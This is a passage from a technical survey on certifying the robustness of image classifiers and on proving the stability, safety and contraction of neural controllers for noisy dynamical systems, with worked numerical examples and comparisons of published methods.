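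### The gap to uncertified models

Certification still greatly reduces ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. The standard ResNet-18 that Delattre and colleagues used as a baseline reached 69.8% with about 12 million weights, compared with 57.0% for the two-billion-weight LipNeXt.

The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where a 512-million-weight LipNeXt trained with generated images reached 92.7% accuracy, with certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Brau and colleagues report that the best uncertified model keeps 74% accuracy under attack, which is only an upper limit on its true robustness. The attacker in that benchmark can change every pixel value by up to 8/255. Such a change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about four times the larger of LipNeXt's two radii.

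More data helps both kinds of model, but with diminishing returns. The uncertified model was trained on 300 million generated images, and Brau and colleagues cite a scaling law that predicts it would need roughly a billion times as much computation to reach the plateau of about 90%. They also cite a finding that doubling a certified model's training set adds about 5% to its certified accuracy.

### Attention layers

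The product bound does not apply to transformers with standard attention, because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. An attention layer replaces each token in a sequence with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of pairs of tokens, so changing one token changes both the values being averaged and their weights.

For example, if two tokens have values a and b and all the layer's learned weights are 1, the new value of the first token is pa + (1 − p)b, where p = 1/(1 + e^(ab − a²)). At a = 0, its derivative with respect to a is ½ + b²/4. This is 25.5 when b = 10 and about 2,500 when b = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every b. If the inputs have a limited range, the constant is finite but can be very large.

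Some researchers replace the products with squared distances between tokens. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the resulting bound no longer depends on the size of the input, but it still depends on the number of tokens. LipsFormer replaces every standard part of a transformer with one that has a finite Lipschitz constant, mainly to make training more stable. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified by this approach at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

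### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier, including a transformer, because it only needs the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input. It is also a Lipschitz method. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier chooses a given class after the program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Brau and colleagues restate a proof that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s, whatever the classifier. If the top two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the certified radius is therefore

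(s/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The noise thus determines the Lipschitz constant, which in a Lipschitz-bounded network comes from the weights. However, Hu and colleagues say that estimating the probabilities takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, so most studies test no more than 1,000 images.

The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label and the allowed failure probability is 0.1%, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.9993. With s = 0.5, the radius is then at most 1.60, and using 100,000 copies would raise it to only 1.91.

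Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% failure rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. At that rate, certifying 50,000 images could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. They chose the radius of 1 because it is common in smoothing research, but their tables include no smoothing results and so don't show which method certifies more images at that radius.

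## Neural controllers for systems with random noise

A neural controller takes the state of a machine, such as a drone's position and velocity, and outputs the forces to apply. To prove that the controller is stable or safe, an engineer checks an inequality at every state instead of simulating every possible path. For a system with random noise, that inequality contains the trace of a Hessian. Hutchinson's estimator can speed up training a controller to satisfy the inequality, but enforcing the inequality requires the exact trace.

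### Where the trace comes from

A Lyapunov function V assigns every state a nonnegative number that is zero only at the target, such as a pendulum balanced upright. If V keeps falling at a rate proportional to its value, the state approaches the target. A barrier function h is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge, so a state that starts inside stays there as long as h never falls below zero. Without noise, the state X moves with velocity f(X), which includes the controller's effect, and V changes at the rate ∇V·f.

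With noise, the motion is

dX = f dt + g dW,

where dW contains one normal random number for each source of noise, with mean 0 and variance dt, and the matrix g determines how each source moves the state. Expanding V to second order gives its change over a short time:

dV ≈ ∇V·(f dt + g dW) + ½(g dW)ᵀ∇²V(g dW).

Here ∇²V is the Hessian of V with respect to the state. Second-order terms are normally negligible over a short time, but dW has a typical size of √dt, so its square is as large as dt. The term containing a single dW averages to zero. In the last term, dW/√dt is a Gaussian probe, and its average gives a trace by the same identity that Hutchinson's estimator uses. The average rate of change of V is therefore

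ℒV = ∇V·f + ½ tr(gᵀ∇²V g).

The trace is positive where V curves upwards, as at the bottom of a bowl, and there the noise raises V on average. A stable controller has to reduce V faster than the noise raises it. If ℒV ≤ −kV for some k > 0, the average of V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−kt).

Computing the trace exactly takes one Hessian-vector product per column of g. With 100 independent noise sources, that is 100 products per state, and training repeats the calculation for a batch of states at every update.

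### Stable on average, unsafe one time in eight

Suppose a single state starts at 0.5 and follows dX = −X dt + X dW, with a safe region between −1 and 1. For V = X², ℒV = −2X² + X² = −X², so V falls on average and the system is stable.

Some paths still leave the safe region. For the function |X|³, the two parts of ℒ cancel because −3|X|³ + 3|X|³ = 0. If each path is stopped when it leaves, the average of |X|³ therefore stays at its starting value, 1/8. Every path either reaches the edge, where |X|³ = 1, or tends to zero, so the probability of leaving is exactly 1/8.

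The same reasoning gives a bound for other systems. If a nonnegative function B is at least 1 outside the safe region and does not rise on average inside it, the probability of ever leaving the region is at most the starting value of B. In the example, B = X² gives a bound of 1/4, which is sound but twice the true probability.

### Training FESSNC with estimated traces

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *FESSNC*, trained controllers for noisy systems in two stages. The first stage trains a controller u together with V and an increasing function α that is zero at zero. The engineer supplies h. At N sampled states, the loss adds the control effort to two penalties:

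max(0, ℒV + kV) and max(0, −ℒh − α(h)).

The second penalty lets h fall while the state is well inside the safe region, but not on average at the edge.

For a system with several sources of noise, training replaces the trace with the average of (∇²V z)·(ggᵀz) over M probes z. By Zhang and colleagues' count, this reduces the computation from order Nd² to order NMd for a system with d state variables. They found that a single probe worked well. If there is only one source of noise, g is a vector and the trace is gᵀ∇²V g, which one Hessian-vector product gives exactly.

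The trace estimate is unbiased, but the penalty computed from it is biased upward, which makes training with random probes stricter than training with the exact trace. Suppose ∇V·f = −3.5, g is the identity matrix and ∇²V has rows (4, 3) and (3, 4). Half the trace is 4, so ℒV = 0.5, which violates even the weakest condition, ℒV ≤ 0. The sign probe (1, 1) estimates ℒV as 3.5, and (1, −1) estimates it as −2.5. These estimates average to the correct value, but with k = 0 the penalty averages 1.75 instead of 0.5. If ∇V·f were −4.5, the condition would hold with ℒV = −0.5, yet the penalty would still average 1.25.

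That is true only if training redraws the probes, because fixed probes can hide a violation. The published algorithm takes the probes as input and has no step for redrawing them.

### Enforcing the condition with exact traces

Because training covers only sampled states, the second stage corrects the controller's output at every state it meets. It replaces u with

u − (max(0, ℒV + kV)/‖∇V‖²) ∇V.

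Adding a vector w to the control changes ℒV by ∇V·w, so the smallest correction that removes the violation lies along ∇V. A similar correction along ∇h enforces the barrier condition. Neither correction requires a search over the state space, because the formula applies at any state.

Zhang and colleagues do not use Hutchinson's estimator here because, as they note, the estimate does not equal the true trace. In the example, the probe (1, −1) returns −2.5, so the formula makes no correction and ℒV stays at 0.5. The probe (1, 1) returns 3.5 and lowers ℒV to −3, much further than necessary. If the controller drew a new probe at every instant, the overcorrections would outweigh the missed corrections on average. But its output would jump randomly, whereas the theory assumes a control that depends continuously on the state.

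The algorithm corrects for safety before stability, so the stability correction can undo part of the safety correction if moving against ∇V also lowers h. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any h with a bounded safe region, there is some V for which a controller can meet both conditions, but training may not produce such a V.

### A safety theorem with a counterexample

Zhang and colleagues state that if ℒh ≥ −α(h) throughout the safe region, a state that starts inside will stay there with probability 1. The one-dimensional system above is a counterexample. With h = 1 − X², ℒh = X², which is never negative, so the condition holds at every state between −1 and 1, yet one path in eight leaves the region. The system is a special case of an example that Zhang and colleagues themselves use to show that a stable controller may be unsafe.

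The proof goes wrong when it averages only over the paths that leave the region. Noise averages to zero over all paths, but not over paths selected because they left.

Keeping every path inside takes a much stronger push. One way to prove safety is to show that 1/h stays finite, and

ℒ(1/h) = −ℒh/h² + ‖gᵀ∇h‖²/h³.

Near the edge, where h approaches zero, the last term dominates. The controller has to push inwards with unlimited force unless the noise across the edge falls to zero. Earlier researchers built their conditions on 1/h, but Zhang and colleagues replaced those conditions because they were too complicated to enforce with a simple formula.

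### Experiments with up to 100 state variables

Zhang and colleagues tested a double pendulum and a simple model of a bicycle, each with four state variables. The bicycle had to reach a target without crossing a circular wall. The table compares FESSNC with other learned controllers on the bicycle task.

| Method | Training time (seconds) | Safe runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FESSNC | 14 | 100% | 100% |
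| SYNC | 125 | 90% | 90% |
| NNDMC | 209 | 100% | 60% |
| RSMC | 435 | 10% | 0% |
| RSMC with a convex network for V | 987 | 90% | 90% |

On the double pendulum, FESSNC took 10 seconds for a complete control process, compared with 147 for GP-MPC, which plans ahead by repeated optimisation. BALSA, which solves a small optimisation problem at each step, took only 3 seconds but controlled the pendulum poorly.

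The largest test synchronised 50 coupled model neurons, with 100 state variables in total. Five sampled trajectories converged without leaving the safe region. This is weak evidence of safety with probability 1, since a system that failed one time in eight would pass all five runs about half the time. As the equations are written, a single source of noise drives all 50 neurons, so one Hessian-vector product gives the exact trace. The experiment shows that the method can handle 100 dimensions, but not that it needs Hutchinson's estimator to do so. For the four-variable systems, the exact trace takes at most four products.

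### Proving a barrier condition over a region

FESSNC can correct its output at any state because it assumes that the controller can push on every state variable directly with unlimited force. Real machines usually have fewer motors than state variables, and their motors have limited power. For such machines, an engineer has to prove in advance that every state in the region has an allowed control that satisfies the condition.

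Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, did this for systems without noise. Their condition has no trace term. Wherever the network h is nonnegative, some allowed control must keep the rate of change of h at or above −h, and h must be negative at every unsafe state. The verifier works as follows:

1. Divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
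2. On each simplex, pass a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound through the network, layer by layer, to enclose h.
3. Enclose the gradient of h in the same way. The gradient is a product of layer Jacobians, so the verifier needs linear bounds on products. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, which gives ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀.
4. Replace the equations of motion with a linear approximation and a proved limit on its error.
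5. Combine these bounds into one linear lower bound on the whole condition. A linear function is smallest at a corner of a simplex, so checking the corners is enough.
6. If the bounds are too loose to decide, split the simplex along its longest edge and try again.

The verifier proved all six test networks valid on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. Five took between 1.7 and 145 seconds, including one with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. The general-purpose solver dReal took 635 seconds on the fastest case and ran out of time on the 128-256-128 network. The sixth network had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but verifying it took 36 minutes and required three million simplices. It was apparently the network for balancing a pole on a cart, a system with four state variables.

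### Adding noise to the proof

Extending this proof to continuous noise would require bounding ½ tr(gᵀ∇²h g) at every state in each simplex, and therefore bounds on second derivatives like those used to certify smooth classifiers. A simple bound replaces the trace with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian times ‖g‖_F². If the Hessian has rows (4, 3) and (3, 4) and g is the identity, this gives 7 × 2 = 14, while the actual trace is 8. The overestimate can grow with the number of state variables because the bound uses the largest curvature for every direction.

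Working in discrete time avoids second derivatives altogether. In *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022) studied systems that receive one random kick per step. They train a nonnegative network B that is at least 1 at every unsafe state and at most γ at every starting state. From any safe state, its average may rise by at most β in one step. Over H steps, the system then stays safe with probability at least

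1 − (γ + βH).

With γ = 0.05, β = 0.001 and 50 steps, for example, the guarantee is 90%.

To prove the condition on the average, the verifier divides both the state space and the range of possible kicks into small regions. In each region, it bounds B after the step by linear functions of the state and the kick, whose averages are easy to compute. For a model of a vehicle, Mathiesen and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons to prove a safety probability of at least 87%. The proof does not depend on random samples, even though the noise in the model is random. An established method based on polynomials either gave a bound of 0% or ran out of computing resources.

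### Contraction

A system is contracting if nearby trajectories converge. A small difference δ between two trajectories changes at the rate Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of f with respect to the state. The ordinary distance between trajectories can grow at first even if they eventually converge. For example, if J has rows (−1, 5) and (0, −1), the difference (1, 1) initially gets longer, but the weighted squared length δ₁² + 25δ₂² always shrinks.

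In general, a contraction metric M(x) is a positive definite matrix that defines the squared length δᵀMδ at each state. The system contracts at rate c if

MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue at any state in the region, where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory.

Contraction also limits the effect of noise. Suppose M is the identity, the system contracts everywhere at rate c, and noise of strength s acts independently on each of n state variables. Let D be the expected squared distance between a noisy trajectory and a noise-free one with the same start. The Hessian of squared distance is 2I, so the trace term is exactly ns², and D changes at a rate of at most −2cD + ns². D therefore never exceeds ns²/(2c). If M varies with the state, its derivatives add more terms.

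In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, Davydov (2025) trained a controller and a metric together and used intervals to prove contraction. For each box of states, the program computes an interval for every neuron's input, then for the slope of its activation function, and then for each entry of the networks' Jacobians. It multiplies and adds these intervals to bound every entry of the contraction matrix. It then builds a matrix G from the upper ends of the diagonal intervals and the largest possible absolute values of the other entries. If G has no positive eigenvalue, neither does the contraction matrix at any state in the box.

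The method certified a pendulum with two state variables, at angles up to 160° on either side of upright. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the metric had two hidden layers of 32. Training took 20,000 passes and started with 256 boxes.

Replacing a matrix's off-diagonal entries with their absolute values can lead to rejecting a valid metric. For example, a 10 × 10 matrix with −1 in every entry has no positive eigenvalue, but the replacement gives it an eigenvalue of 8.

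### Ten state variables

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) removed this source of looseness. Let C be the matrix of interval midpoints and R the matrix of half-widths. To find the largest eigenvalue that the symmetric part of any matrix within the intervals can have, it is enough to check the symmetric parts of the matrices C + SRS, where S is a diagonal matrix with entries of 1 or −1 on its diagonal. With ten state variables, the program checks all 1,024 choices of S. Trying every combination of interval endpoints would take more than 10³⁰ checks.

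They also rearranged the contraction formula to repeat variables less often, because interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as independent. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always zero. In a one-dimensional example, the usual contraction formula gives an interval from −5.75 to 1.5, which is too wide to prove contraction. An equivalent formula with fewer repetitions gives −5 to 0, which is narrow enough to prove it.

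The test system was a quadrotor drone with ten state variables. The region included tilts of up to 22.5° in two directions, and the program split the region only along those two angles, into 100 boxes. Splitting all ten variables as finely would have produced ten billion boxes.

| Work | System | State variables | Hidden layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | Cart and pole (apparently) | 4 | 64, 64 | 36 minutes |
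| Davydov | Pendulum | 2 | 16, 16 (controller); 32, 32 (metric) | – |
| Li and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | – | 5.8 hours |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | 32, 32 (each network) | 11 minutes, including training |

The slowest proof in the table comes from *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). The method compares pairs of nearby states before and after one time step, so it needs no Jacobian and can handle ReLU controllers. But the verifier has to search over both the state and the difference between the paired states, which doubles the number of dimensions. Proofs for three other systems with two state variables and no neural controller took between 62 and 290 seconds.

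Checking a grid of states scales far worse with dimension. In *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, Preciado (2026) gives a sufficient number of grid points when a Lipschitz constant bounds how much the condition can change between them. If each state variable ranges from −1 to 1, the Lipschitz constant is 10 and the condition holds with a margin of 1, this number is 256 for two state variables and about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for ten. Preciado verified systems with up to three state variables and found that some of them needed only a constant metric, not a neural network.

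A proof of contraction over a box also does not show that trajectories stay in the box. Preciado points out that the guaranteed convergence may fail even for two trajectories that both stay inside, because the proof relies on a path of states connecting them, and that path may leave the box. Some simulated quadrotor trajectories left the verified region. The controller brought them back, but the proof by Harapanahalli and colleagues does not cover their behavior outside it.
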